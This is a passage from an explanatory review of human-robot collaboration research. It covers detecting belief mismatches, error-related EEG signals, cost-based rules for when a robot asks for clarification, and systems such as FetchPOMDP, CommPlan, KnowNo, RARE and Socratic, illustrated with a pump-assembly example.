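| Unsupported belief | A member believes something that nothing available can confirm or refute. | The worker thinks the supplier has changed the rubber. |

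Each type of misalignment requires different evidence. A program can find a contradiction by comparing two people's models, but it can find a false belief only if it also knows the truth, because both people may share the belief. Omissions are hard for a robot to detect because someone who hasn't heard a fact behaves normally until the fact matters. They are therefore a common source of misalignment without any inconsistency.

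Kowalyshyn and Scheutz studied 20 pairs of people playing a video game. Both players stood on the same tower and had to find and photograph objects. One had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. They talked over an audio link during four eight-minute levels. A detector based on a language model read the transcripts, tracked each player's beliefs, goals and commitments, and counted the discrepancies.

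It found 1,447 discrepancies in total, with between 44 and 176 per pair. That is more than two a minute on average, so a robot that asked about every one would be asking questions almost constantly. Omissions were the most common type, and their pattern was the most stable from level to level. Contradictions varied more, and many pairs had fewer of them by the end. False and unsupported beliefs were rare.

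Kowalyshyn and Scheutz then tried to predict each pair's count in the fourth level by averaging its counts in the first three. The correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. They warn against reading much into this. If some pairs always have many discrepancies and others always have few, the earlier counts will predict the later ones even if the discrepancies don't cause any future problems. The test also predicts only the number of discrepancies. It doesn't predict how well the pair will do or when a particular misunderstanding will occur, and a robot deciding whether to fetch a cover needs to know the latter.

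All of these results depend on the detector, and there is little evidence for it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the discrepancies it detected with the game performance of two pairs. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 out of 19 points for finding targets, and the pair with more scored 5. They describe this as a strong correlation, but two pairs can't establish one. Even if discrepancies had nothing to do with performance, the pair with fewer would come out ahead about half the time.

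They also state that the detector tracked mental models as well as human annotators do, and refer to separate work then under review. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025), gives some idea of how hard this tracking is, although the later paper does not say whether it used the same detector. The earlier study used six recorded dialogues in which one person searched a building while another gave directions from an incomplete map. Three language models and a pair of human annotators each read the transcripts and wrote down what both speakers believed after every utterance. Two annotators who could also watch video of the search produced the correct version. A language model then compared the other versions with it and listed the differences.

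The researchers checked the judge's output by hand for one dialogue. Between 73% and 88% of the discrepancies it reported in accounts written by language models were real, compared with only 52% in the account written by people. If the later detector made errors at these rates, about 180 to 690 of its 1,447 discrepancies would be false.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But some of the difficulty would remain, because the human annotators who didn't have the video also made many mistakes. People don't say everything they see, and a program that has only their words can't recover what they left out. A robot at a workbench has cameras, so it may be able to tell what each person could see.

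### Predicting what the person does not know

A robot can use this information to predict a misalignment before anyone acts on it. For example, if the robot changes something while the worker is out of the room, it can infer that the worker doesn't know about the change.

The HATP/EHDA planner, from the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, provides a basis for detecting this disagreement. Its name stands for human-aware task planning by emulating human decisions and actions. The planner has one hierarchical task network for the robot and another for the person. It treats the person as someone the robot can't control, and prepares a response to each choice the person might make. The original version assumed that the person knew about every action as soon as it happened, unless a programmer had specified otherwise.

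Favier, Shekhar and Alami (2022), in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks*, replaced this assumption with a model of what the person can observe. Their main example is a person and a robot cooking pasta. The person goes to another room to get the pasta, and meanwhile the robot turns on the stove and adds salt to the water. In a follow-up, Favier, Shekhar and Alami, in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, the robot also cleans the counter. The planner goes through these steps:

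1. It labels each fact as observable or inferable. Anyone in the kitchen can see that the stove is on. Nobody can see salt in the water, so a person knows about it only if they added it or were there when the robot did.
2. After each robot action, it updates its estimate of the person's beliefs only if the person was present.
3. When the person comes back, it corrects their beliefs about everything they can now see. The person learns that the stove is on but still believes that the water has no salt.
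4. It works out what the person might do next given their beliefs, and what they might do if they knew the truth. If the two differ, the false belief is relevant. Here the person might add salt again, so the belief about salt is relevant. Not knowing that the counter is clean doesn't affect what the person does, so the robot says nothing about it.
5. It searches for the smallest set of facts that would make the remaining false beliefs irrelevant, and adds a step in which the robot tells the person those facts. Alternatively, the robot can wait and add the salt when the person is there to see it.

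Favier and colleagues ran the planner on 1,536 generated problems involving cooking, packing boxes and servicing a car. The person had at least one false belief in more than 87.5% of them. The planner always found a valid plan, and the robot had to tell the person something in 72.6% of the plans, or 68.1% when it could also delay an action. This reduction is small, but it could be useful where speech is hard to hear. The original planner found valid plans for only 18.7% of the problems, but this is not a demanding comparison because it was not designed to handle false beliefs without extra programming.

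These tests involved no people, so they don't show whether the planner estimates real people's beliefs correctly. The planner assumes that everyone in a room notices what happens there, but someone can easily stand next to a robot and not notice it adding salt. It also assumes that the robot is always right. If the designers specified that the robot believes a seal is sound and the worker believes it is cracked, the planner would treat the worker's belief as false, and the robot would tell the worker that the seal is sound.

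The planner also assumes that the person either knows the truth or is wrong. Someone who comes back to the kitchen may suspect that the robot has added salt but not be sure. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) presents a planner that tracks everything the person thinks might have happened. In its example, a person and a robot sort cubes into two closed boxes, and the cubes from each table have to end up in separate boxes. A person who has been at the other table doesn't know which box the robot has used. The robot can tell them, wait for them to ask, or keep back a cube to put in the box while they are watching.

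This is much closer to how people think, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly. With two cubes, planning took about 14 seconds. With three, it took 16 minutes if the robot could do up to two things unseen, and 3.5 hours if it could do up to four. Because planning happens before the work starts, a factory could accept this wait for a job that never changes, but it could not use the planner to respond when a worker leaves unexpectedly. An evaluation with users was still under way in 2024.

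### Error signals in the brain

All these methods have to infer what the person believes or wants, but the person can often see at once that the robot is doing the wrong thing. When people notice an error, their own or someone else's, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can typically detect within half a second. A robot that could read this signal would know it had made a mistake without knowing what the person wanted, so the signal could work even when the person's goal is outside the robot's hypothesis space.

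In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used a person's EEG signals to control Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The person sat half a metre away, wearing a cap with 48 electrodes. A light showed which of two objects was correct. Baxter chose one at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and moved its arm sideways to show its choice. If the program then detected an error signal, Baxter switched to the other object before reaching forward.

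Sometimes the program misread the signal and Baxter went the wrong way despite the person's reaction. This produced a second error signal, which was often much easier to recognise than the first. The researchers analysed these second signals only after the experiment, but proposed that a future system could use them to correct the robot again.

The experiment showed that the idea could work with untrained people, but under favourable conditions. Twelve people took part, and Baxter responded to the brain signals of only five. The researchers left out one of the five because he was meditating. The program needed 50 trials from each person before it could start, and a switch under the robot's arm signalled exactly when the movement began. Baxter also made the wrong initial choice in 30% of trials. A useful robot would make far fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the detected signals would be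 false alarms. *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, from the same year, says that such systems could still be more accurate.

The signal would also be less informative at the pump station than it was for Baxter. Baxter was choosing between two objects, so knowing that one was wrong identified the other as correct. A worker's reaction to the sight of a cover wouldn't show whether they want a new seal, an inspector or a moment to think. The robot also has to show its next action to get a reaction, so it can't detect a misalignment from this signal while it is still planning. Because people produce the same kind of signal when they make a mistake themselves, a worker who drops a screw could cause the robot to withdraw a cover that the worker wants.

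Later researchers have used error signals to train robots. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for treating the signal as a simple yes or no, and notes that many had to be recalibrated for each user. It uses the signal's estimated strength as a graded reward. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) trained its signal detector in advance, and reports that the feedback helped a robot arm learn faster to reach past obstacles. Noise is less of a problem in training, where the robot can learn from many reactions and the errors partly cancel out, than when a robot is already holding out the wrong part and has only one reaction to go on.

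## Deciding whether to ask

A robot that notices something odd has reason to doubt its task model, but that doubt doesn't always justify asking for clarification. The trigger, the rule that decides when doubt leads to a clarification request, has to weigh the drawbacks of asking against the consequences of being wrong.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong part costs 20 seconds at the pump station, because the worker has to refuse it and the arm has to go back. Asking "cover or new seal?" costs 4 seconds. If the robot's best guess is wrong with probability p, acting on the guess loses 20p seconds on average. Asking always loses 4 seconds, provided the answer is right. The robot should therefore ask when

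p × cost of the error > cost of the question

Dividing both sides by the loss from the error gives a threshold for p, which here is 4/20, or 20%. The table shows this threshold applied to beliefs from earlier sections. In each case the robot's best guess is "cover".

| Situation | Chance that "cover" is wrong | Average loss from bringing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seal is in and nothing unusual has happened | 10% | 2.0 s | Bring the cover |
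| The worker reaches back towards the seal | 47% | 9.4 s | Ask |
| The worker lifts the housing away, and the robot considers only "cover" and "new seal" | 5% | 1.0 s | Bring the cover |
| The worker lifts the housing away, and the robot also considers "other" | 22% | 4.4 s | Ask |

If there is a 10% chance that the worker wants a new seal, the robot will sometimes bring a cover by mistake. It still should not ask, because asking on ten pumps would take 40 seconds and prevent one 20-second mistake. At 47%, the worker is still more likely to want the cover, but the robot should ask.

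The last two rows describe the same worker making the same movement, so the rule is only as reliable as the probability it uses. If the designers had given "other" a starting belief of 1% instead of 2%, the chance of being wrong would have been 14%, and the robot would have brought the cover. Small errors near the threshold waste little time, since at 22% a question saves only 0.4 seconds on average. The larger danger is a robot that computes 5% when the true chance is much higher.

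The rule also holds only if the answer can change what the robot does. If the arm has no seals left to fetch and nothing else useful to do, asking is pointless even at 47%.

### When the answer may be wrong

In a noisy factory, the robot might mishear one answer in ten and bring the wrong part. Asking then loses 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 seconds on average, and the threshold rises to 30%. The robot should still ask at 47%, but no longer at 22%.

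When the robot is already fairly sure, an unreliable answer can be useless. Suppose it starts at 90% for "cover" and hears "new seal", and the answers it hears are right 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "new seal" and 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "cover", so asking takes 4 seconds and leaves the two equally likely.

### When a mistake is very expensive

Now suppose the arm presses the cover on by itself, and pressing it over a bad seal ruins the pump. The error now loses 2,000 seconds, a hundred times as much as before, so the threshold falls to 4/2,000, or 0.2%. The robot's doubt on an ordinary pump is 10%, so it will ask almost every time. To act without asking, it would have to be more than 99.8% sure, and nobody can estimate a worker's intentions that accurately.

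Asking constantly also gives little protection. If one answer in ten is wrong, following the answers loses an average of 4 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 204 seconds per pump, compared with 200 for pressing the cover on without asking. Stopping for a minute to inspect the seal would lose far less time, and it would be better still to redesign the step so that a gauge checks the seal or the worker presses the cover on. When the rule makes a robot ask almost every time, changing the step will probably help more than changing the questions.

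### Watching, undoing, stopping and announcing

A robot in doubt can do other things besides asking, and some of them are often cheaper.

The robot can watch for longer. When the worker reaches back, one more second may show whether their fingers go under the edge of the seal. If the robot then chooses correctly nine times in ten, watching loses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 seconds, which is less than asking would. If it chooses correctly only three times in four, watching loses an average of 6 seconds, and asking is better. Watching doesn't help while two intents produce the same movements.

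The robot can also act in a way that is easy to undo. If the arm carries the cover halfway and pauses, turning back might take 6 seconds instead of 20, which raises the threshold for asking to 67%. Alternatively, the robot can bring both parts on one tray. If that takes 3 extra seconds, it is better than asking whenever the worker wants one of the two.

Stopping makes sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. But the robot learns nothing about what the worker wants by stopping, and an arm that stops while holding a heavy part over the bench may leave the worker worse off.

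Finally, the robot can announce what it is about to do and carry on unless the worker objects, as Leonardo did with gestures. Suppose hearing "bringing the cover" takes 1 second of the worker's attention. If the cover is wrong, the worker objects in time four times out of five, which limits the loss to 5 seconds. When the worker doesn't object in time, the mistake loses the full 20 seconds. If p is the probability that the cover is wrong, the average loss is 1 + 8p seconds.

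| Chance that "cover" is wrong | Act silently | Announce and act | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 4 s |
| 10% | 2.0 s | 1.8 s | 4 s |
| 22% | 4.4 s | 2.8 s | 4 s |
| 47% | 9.4 s | 4.8 s | 4 s |

With these invented figures, the robot should act silently below about 8%, announce between 8% and 38%, and ask above that. Announcing is worthwhile only if the worker is listening. If the worker objects in time in only one case in five, announcing is never the best choice.

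### Planners that weigh questions against actions

The rule above accounts for only the next step. A robot that can ask, wait and act in any order has to consider sequences of these actions, because one question now may make two later ones unnecessary. Several research groups have built planners for this using POMDPs, which treat the person's intent as a hidden variable and a question as an action with a penalty.

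In 2017, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, in *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, presented FetchPOMDP, a planner for a robot that hands over objects people request by speaking and pointing. To ask a question, the robot holds its arm over an object and says "this one?" The planner scores the robot's actions as follows:

- Picking the right object earns 10 points.
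- Picking the wrong object loses 12.5 points.
- Asking loses 6 points.
- Waiting loses 1 point.

The researchers first set these costs to match the seconds each action took, then tuned them in simulation and a small pilot study.

Suppose the robot is choosing between two identical markers, and p is the probability that the likelier one is wrong. Picking the likelier one scores 10 − 22.5p on average, while asking first and then picking the right one scores 4, so asking is better when p is above about 27%. FetchPOMDP simulates two actions ahead, samples what the person might say or do, and picks the action with the best expected score, rather than applying a preset threshold. It assumes that people answer truthfully 99% of the time, so a "no" about one marker moves nearly all the probability to the other.

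Sixteen people asked a Baxter robot for bowls, markers and spoons. For half the people, the objects stood far apart, so pointing was clear. For the other half, identical objects lay 15 centimetres apart and the person stood more than 3 metres away. Each person worked with a version of the robot that never asked questions, one that always asked at least once, and one that used FetchPOMDP.

When pointing was unclear, FetchPOMDP was 11.1% more accurate than a robot that never asked questions and about a second faster than one that always asked. When pointing was clear, all three robots were more than 97% accurate, and always asking wasted 3.3 seconds per request. Eric Rosen explained in Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) that a question from a robot that is already certain "just takes up time".

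Asking more questions did not make the robot more accurate. Each answer gave the speech recogniser another chance to fail, and it repeatedly mistook "yes" for "hand". But a robot that never asked sometimes got stuck waiting for more evidence, and the person didn't realise it needed any.

The reported p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. One is below 10⁻²¹, which a comparison of eight people cannot produce, so the analysis must have treated individual requests as independent. The test also involved a person who stood still and wanted one object, with no task in progress.

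CommPlan (2020) handles a longer task and more kinds of message. In *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Unhelkar, Li and Shah had a person make four sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice into cups in the same small kitchen. The two could not work at the same spot at once. The robot could say where it was going, ask where the person was going, or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular place. The planner chose a movement or a message every 0.3 seconds.

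CommPlan makes a message more expensive if it follows closely on another:

cost = a × exp((1 − t/h) × ln b)

Here t is the time since the robot last spoke, and h is how long after one message another counts as an interruption. After that, the penalty stays at its minimum, a. With the values the researchers used (a = 1, b = 15, h = 3 seconds), the penalty is 15 points for a message sent immediately after another, about 4 after 1.5 seconds, and 1 after 3 seconds or more. A penalty that depends on timing is more realistic than a flat 4 seconds per question, though the researchers chose the numbers themselves.

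The model also allows for bad answers, assuming that a person answers 90% of questions and that 90% of the answers the robot registers are true. If the pump robot acted on its best guess whenever it got no answer, these figures would raise its threshold from 20% to 32%.

Fifteen people worked with a robot that used CommPlan, with a silent robot, and with a robot that followed fixed rules, such as asking whenever every destination had a probability below 35%.

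| Robot | Task score (higher is better) | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Fixed rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan's task score was significantly better than the other two. Neither time nor participants' ratings of the robots differed significantly. The task score doesn't include a penalty for messages, but the penalty would have to exceed 10 points per message to cancel CommPlan's lead over silence.

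CommPlan's advantage likely came from choosing better messages at better moments, and from planning its movements and messages together. The fixed-rule robot planned its movements as if it could not speak, which put it at a disadvantage. In MIT CSAIL's *Teaching robots workplace etiquette*, Shen Li compares many fixed-rule robots to a co-worker "who keeps bugging you on Slack", but frequent interruptions don't explain this result, since CommPlan sent more messages than the fixed rules did. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from questions, because CommPlan could also give information and make requests.

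*Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) combines a POMDP with a hierarchical task network to track a person's progress through several household tasks at once. Its planner, D4GR, asks whether the person has just done a particular action. It earns 5 points for questioning a wrong step and loses 5 for questioning a correct one.

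In 880 simulated trials, D4GR asked 68% fewer questions than a robot that asked at every step. But the questions added little accuracy. With the least reliable sensors, D4GR identified the person's goal 1% more accurately than a program that never asked, and the next action 2% to 4% more accurately. When the person also switched between goals, D4GR did slightly worse than that program because it asked about irrelevant actions. It took 11 to 29 seconds to plan each step. That may be acceptable for reminding someone to use soap, but at the pump station, deciding whether to ask would take longer than asking and hearing the answer. Idrees and colleagues demonstrated the system on a robot but have not tested it with users.

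### The case for adapting silently

These results support staying silent more strongly than one might expect from work on asking. A silent robot was as accurate as any when pointing was clear, and it scored better on average than CommPlan's fixed rules. Fang and colleagues' drone finished shared tasks about a quarter faster by watching where the person was going, without asking anything.

Staying silent is especially reasonable when a minor mistake teaches the robot something lasting. Suppose a new worker takes parts with either the left or the right hand, and the robot doesn't know which. Guessing loses 10 seconds on average, while asking takes 4. If one mistake is enough for the robot to learn the preference permanently, guessing loses 6 seconds more in total over months of work. Staying silent also keeps the worker's attention on the pump and works when the factory is too loud for speech.

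The argument fails when the intent changes from pump to pump, because the robot can't use its last mistake to predict what the worker wants done with the next damaged seal. It also fails when mistakes have serious consequences or the worker's movements are ambiguous, as with the closely spaced markers. A sensible default is for the robot to learn habits by watching and ask only about one-off decisions.

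### Choosing questions that can change the plan

Fang and colleagues' system has a second mode, in which the drone asks for clarification. An operator gives it a spoken instruction, such as to fetch medicine and take it to an injured person. The drone may be unsure which object the operator means, or whether it can fly past an obstacle.

A language model first gives each object a probability of being the target. If more than one object's probability exceeds a threshold, the drone compares the objects' sizes or distances, asks the operator, or sometimes picks at random. It then searches for routes and lists the uncertain obstacles each route depends on. The drone never asks about an obstacle that affects no candidate route.

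For the remaining obstacles, the planner works out the cheapest way to ask. V(s) is the expected cost of all further questions when the drone knows s:

V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U|λ₂ + E V(s after the answers about U)]

U is the set of obstacles to ask about next, and |U| is its size. Each round of questions adds a penalty of λ₁, and each obstacle in the round adds λ₂. E is the average over possible answers, weighted by probability. V is zero once only one route remains possible. The planner works backwards from those final states, which is practical because few obstacles matter at once.

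Fang and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 and λ₂ to 1. In an invented example, a drone can take the direct route only if it can pass both a fire and a net, and otherwise it must take a detour. The chance that it can pass is 5% for the fire and 80% for the net.

- Asking about both at once costs 10 + 2 = 12.
- Asking about the fire first costs 11, plus a second question 5% of the time, for an average of 11.55.
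- Asking about the net first costs 11, plus a second question 80% of the time, for an average of 19.8.

The drone should ask about the fire, because the answer will probably settle the route by itself.

In physical tests with three instructions, this method asked an average of 1.3 questions per instruction, compared with 2.7 for a drone that asked about every uncertainty. Fang and colleagues report this as a 51.9% reduction in "interaction cost". Both methods always succeeded, while a drone that never asked succeeded a third of the time. The comparison shows that leaving out irrelevant questions is worthwhile, but a drone that asks about everything is a weak baseline. Total planning time fell by only 11%, from 13.35 to 11.84 seconds.

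The recursion is also narrower than the pump rule because it has no term for how bad a wrong route would be, so the drone can't settle for 95% certainty. It keeps asking until the answers leave only one route, and it assumes that every answer is true. At the pump station, where "cover" and "new seal" always lead to different actions, such a planner would ask at every pump.

The drone's system chooses a silent or questioning mode based on the type of task. Fang and colleagues leave switching between the modes for future work, but a robot co-worker needs this ability because it would normally watch and speak up only when its confidence dropped.

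### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

All these methods depend on the robot's probabilities, which may be very inaccurate. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking those probabilities against past cases. It returns a set of options that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The robot acts if the set has one option and asks if it has more.

Suppose the designers have recordings of 19 pumps and know what the worker wanted each time. For each pump, they note the probability that the robot gave to the right option. For 90% coverage, they take the second lowest of these 19 probabilities, say 15%. On a new pump, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%.

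This works because, if the new pump is like the others, its number is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. It falls below the second lowest in only two of those positions, or 10% of the time. The argument holds even if the robot's probabilities are poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often.

With this cut-off, the robot acts when the probabilities are 90% for "cover" and 10% for "new seal", but asks when they are 53% and 47%. It also asks when the worker lifts the housing away and the probability of "other" is 18%.

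The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. A new seal supplier could break this assumption, as could workers who change their behaviour once they learn how the robot reacts. The guarantee is also an average over all pumps. Since one seal in ten is bad, a robot that always returned the set "cover" would be wrong about every bad seal but still reach 90% coverage without ever asking.

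The designers also choose the 90%, and the method doesn't tie it to how much harm a mistake would do. A figure of 90% would be much too low for the cover that ruins a pump.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. Suppose a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model proposes several actions and scores each one. Conformal prediction determines which actions stay in the prediction set, and the robot asks for help if more than one does. If the person then chooses correctly and the robot carries out the choice, the coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee about how often the robot succeeds.

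Conformal prediction can't reveal that the right option is missing from the list, because it only selects from the options it has. KnowNo therefore adds "an option not listed here" as a further choice. This helps only when the language model gives that choice a high enough score. At the pump station, a worker who reaches for a sound seal to clean the groove beneath it leaves "other" at about 2%, far below the 15% cut-off. The robot would ask, but it would offer only "cover" and "new seal". (Researchers have also applied conformal prediction to surgery, which a later section covers.)

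Later systems train the robot to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model to ask about vague requests in simulated homes. This type of model turns images and instructions directly into robot actions. It can learn when questions are useful without a separate trigger, but it lacks KnowNo's statistical guarantee.

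### Learning when to ask over several days

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that helps the same household for days and can learn from earlier answers. At each step, the robot infers the person's overall intent and decides whether to ask about it, then infers what help the person needs and decides whether to ask about that. It can therefore ask up to two questions per step, within a daily limit.

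He and colleagues compared eight ways of making the decision. One of them learns to minimise the same costs as the pump rule, with a charge for asking and another for acting wrongly without asking. Their main version uses reinforcement learning with these rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

| | The robot needed to ask | The robot did not need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| It asks | 1 − c | −c |
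| It does not ask | −1 | 1 |

If the probability that the robot needs to ask is p, asking earns p − c on average and staying silent earns 1 − 2p, so asking is better only when p exceeds (1 + c)/3. Even when c is zero, p must exceed one third, whereas the pump rule would then favor asking at any level of doubt. The rules differ because this reward gives the robot a point for managing alone but none for asking an unnecessary question and then acting correctly.

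The tests used 10 simulated people in 5 simulated homes, with 12 steps a day. The versions that asked generally identified people's needs better than those that didn't. The two learned methods described above were among the most accurate, and they often asked less as they gathered experience. A language model that decided whether to ask based on two examples in its prompt was also accurate, but it asked more often than any other version.

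Asking unsurprisingly helped, because the simulated person answered with the true intent or need, and the robot used that answer in place of its own guess. Real people mishear, give vague answers and get tired of questions, so the simulation is better evidence about which methods ask unnecessary questions than about how much a household would benefit from asking.

He and colleagues also propose a score for comparing robots, called clarification utility:

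U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A silent robot that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right scores 1/2, or 0.5. The silent robot gets the higher score even though it is wrong at 40% of steps. At the pump station, the silent robot would lose 0.4 × 20 = 8 seconds per pump, and the robot that always asks would lose 4 seconds.

The same problem affects single questions. If a robot currently scores U, one more question raises its score only if the chance that the question turns a wrong action into a right one is greater than U. A robot with a higher score should therefore ask less, even about the cases it finds hardest. At 0.6, it should ask only when it is more than 60% likely to be wrong, and at 0.9, only when it is more than 90% likely.

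He and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalizes every question equally, and they report accuracy alongside it. But the score also ignores how much time is lost to a mistake. For the pump station, a better measure would be the average time lost per pump, 20 × error rate + 4 × questions per pump. Each factory would replace the 20 and the 4 with the time it loses to a mistake and to a question.

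## What to ask, and whose model to correct

When the worker removes a seal that the robot has recorded as sound, the robot has evidence that its task model doesn't match the worker's intent, but not yet evidence of who is wrong. The camera may have missed a crack, or the worker may have mistaken a smear of grease for one. The robot can ask the worker and revise its own model, explain what the worker seems to have overlooked, or stop the job so that they can compare plans.

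### Who is mistaken

The right response depends mostly on what the disagreement is about.

| Disagreement | What can settle it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The robot expects the worker to want the cover, but the worker wants a new seal. | The worker's answer | Ask, and revise the robot's model |
| The robot has the seal recorded as sound, but the worker thinks it is cracked. | A gauge or a closer look | Check before revising either model |
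| The seal now goes in lip down, but the worker still fits it lip up. | The current drawing | Explain, and correct the worker's model |
| The worker expects the robot to fetch the new seal, and the robot expects the worker to. | Nothing, since neither is wrong | Stop and agree on a plan |

Workers are the authority on what they want, but not on whether a seal is cracked. If nobody can check the seal straight away, the best guide is how often each side makes mistakes. Suppose one seal in ten is cracked. The camera misses 30% of cracks, the worker misses 10%, and each of them sees a crack in 2% of sound seals. If the camera reports a sound seal and the worker reports a crack, Bayes' rule gives:

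- Cracked: 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.027
- Sound: 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.018

The worker has about a 60% chance of being right. If the camera missed only 5% of cracks, that chance would fall to 20%. The calculation assumes that the worker and the camera err independently, which is doubtful for a hairline crack that is hard for anyone to see.

Even a robot that is probably right shouldn't always correct the worker. If it fetches a new seal when the old one was sound, the factory wastes a seal, but if it talks the worker out of replacing a cracked one, the pump leaks. When a wrong correction loses ten times as much as a right one saves, the robot should correct the worker only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure that the old seal is sound. With the better camera it is 80% sure, so it should fetch the new seal.

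### RARE: explaining what the person has missed

Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, designed Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), a system for cases where the robot is the expert. While Reddy and colleagues' method attributed odd actions to a false idea of how the world works, RARE attributes them to a gap in what the person knows about the reward, meaning what counts as success or failure in the task. If one corner of a grid is worth 10 points and another is worth 100, someone who heads for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100.

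The method works as follows:

1. It divides the reward into pieces and lists every combination of pieces that the person might know.
2. For each combination, it works out how a rational person who knew only those pieces would act.
3. It compares the person's actions with these predictions and estimates which pieces the person knows.
4. It simulates the rest of the task for someone with that knowledge. Then it adds each missing piece in turn and simulates the task again.
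5. It picks the single piece that would improve the outcome most. If telling the person is worth the interruption, the robot names the action, the failure it will lead to, and the reason.

Three pieces give 8 combinations, but ten give 1,024. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes unmanageable.

A more serious limit is that RARE assumes the robot's reward is correct. Suppose the pump station's designers rewarded "seal in the housing" and "cover on", but left out the condition of the seal. When the worker removes a cracked seal, the best-fitting explanation is that the worker doesn't know the housing needs one, so the robot would announce that the pump will leak without a seal. RARE can't detect the gap in the robot's reward because it attributes every departure from the best plan to the person's ignorance. It also considers only what the worker's model is missing,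 so it can't represent a worker who wrongly believes that every seal needs grease.

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people aged 18 to 30, recruited at a university. Each played a version of Sudoku with Sawyer, an industrial robot arm. The person and the robot filled opposite sides of a 6 × 6 grid with coloured blocks at the same time. No row could repeat a colour, and no block could touch another of the same colour. Nobody could move a block once it was on the board, so a move that looked legal could make the game impossible to finish. Before placing a block, players had to put it in a staging area and do a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to object.

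When players were about to make a fatal move, the Sawyer robot warned some only that the move would cause failure and told others which rule they would end up breaking. The game ended in failure for 8 of the 10 players who were given no reason and 2 of the 10 who were given one. The other six players made no fatal choices, so they got no warning.

If reasons made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But Tabrez and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison. They had expected both kinds of warning to prevent failure. Players who heard reasons rated the robot as more helpful than the other two groups did. Their ratings of its intelligence were significantly higher than those from players it never interrupted, but not significantly higher than those from players it warned without reasons. Sociability ratings did not differ significantly. The players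 it never interrupted are also a poor baseline, because they ended up in that group by playing well.

Most players who ignored the unexplained warnings wrote that they had no reason to trust them. Of the two who failed despite hearing explanations, one was too absorbed in the game to take in the words, and the other had started to see Sawyer as a competitor.

The study shows that people are more likely to accept a correction when it comes with a reason. Sawyer had learned every solution in advance and its warnings were always right, so the study doesn't show that RARE can identify who is mistaken. One player thought his move was correct but wrote, "I was able to trust him easily when he gave the reasons". At the pump station, a worker who trusted a mistaken robot in the same way could put a cracked seal back into a pump.

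When the robot gives a reason for its instruction, the worker can check that reason. A worker told only "leave the seal in" can't tell where the robot went wrong, but one who also hears "because the housing needs a seal" can reply "this one's cracked". The reply helps only if the robot can revise its own model, and RARE has no step for that.

### Socratic: pausing the team

Several of the researchers who designed the AI Coach for surgical teams later tested a coach that intervenes. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that watches a team, infers what each member is trying to do, and estimates the team's score both if everyone carries on and if everyone follows the best shared plan. If the second score exceeds the first by more than the penalty for pausing plus a safety margin, the program stops the task and recommends that plan.

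The program learned from 40 people how intentions lead to actions. They played two computer games with a simulated robot and marked where they were heading. In Movers, the player and robot carried three heavy boxes to a truck, and both had to lift each box. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck rescued seven people from three sites, one of which needed both vehicles. Players could see only part of the map and couldn't communicate with the robot.

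Seo and colleagues then ran a randomized trial with 60 new people, 30 with the coach and 30 without. Everyone played a practice round and three scored rounds of each game, again with a simulated robot.

| | Movers | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the coach | 78.6 | 5.3 |
| Average score with the coach | 90.8 | 6.1 |
| Average number of pauses | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Average rating of the coach (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 3.28 |

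In Movers, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 21.7 to 8.4, so the coach seems mainly to have prevented very bad rounds. The reported significance levels look too strong for 30 people per group with this much variation, probably because the analysis counted each person's three rounds as independent. This matters most for the small difference in Flood.

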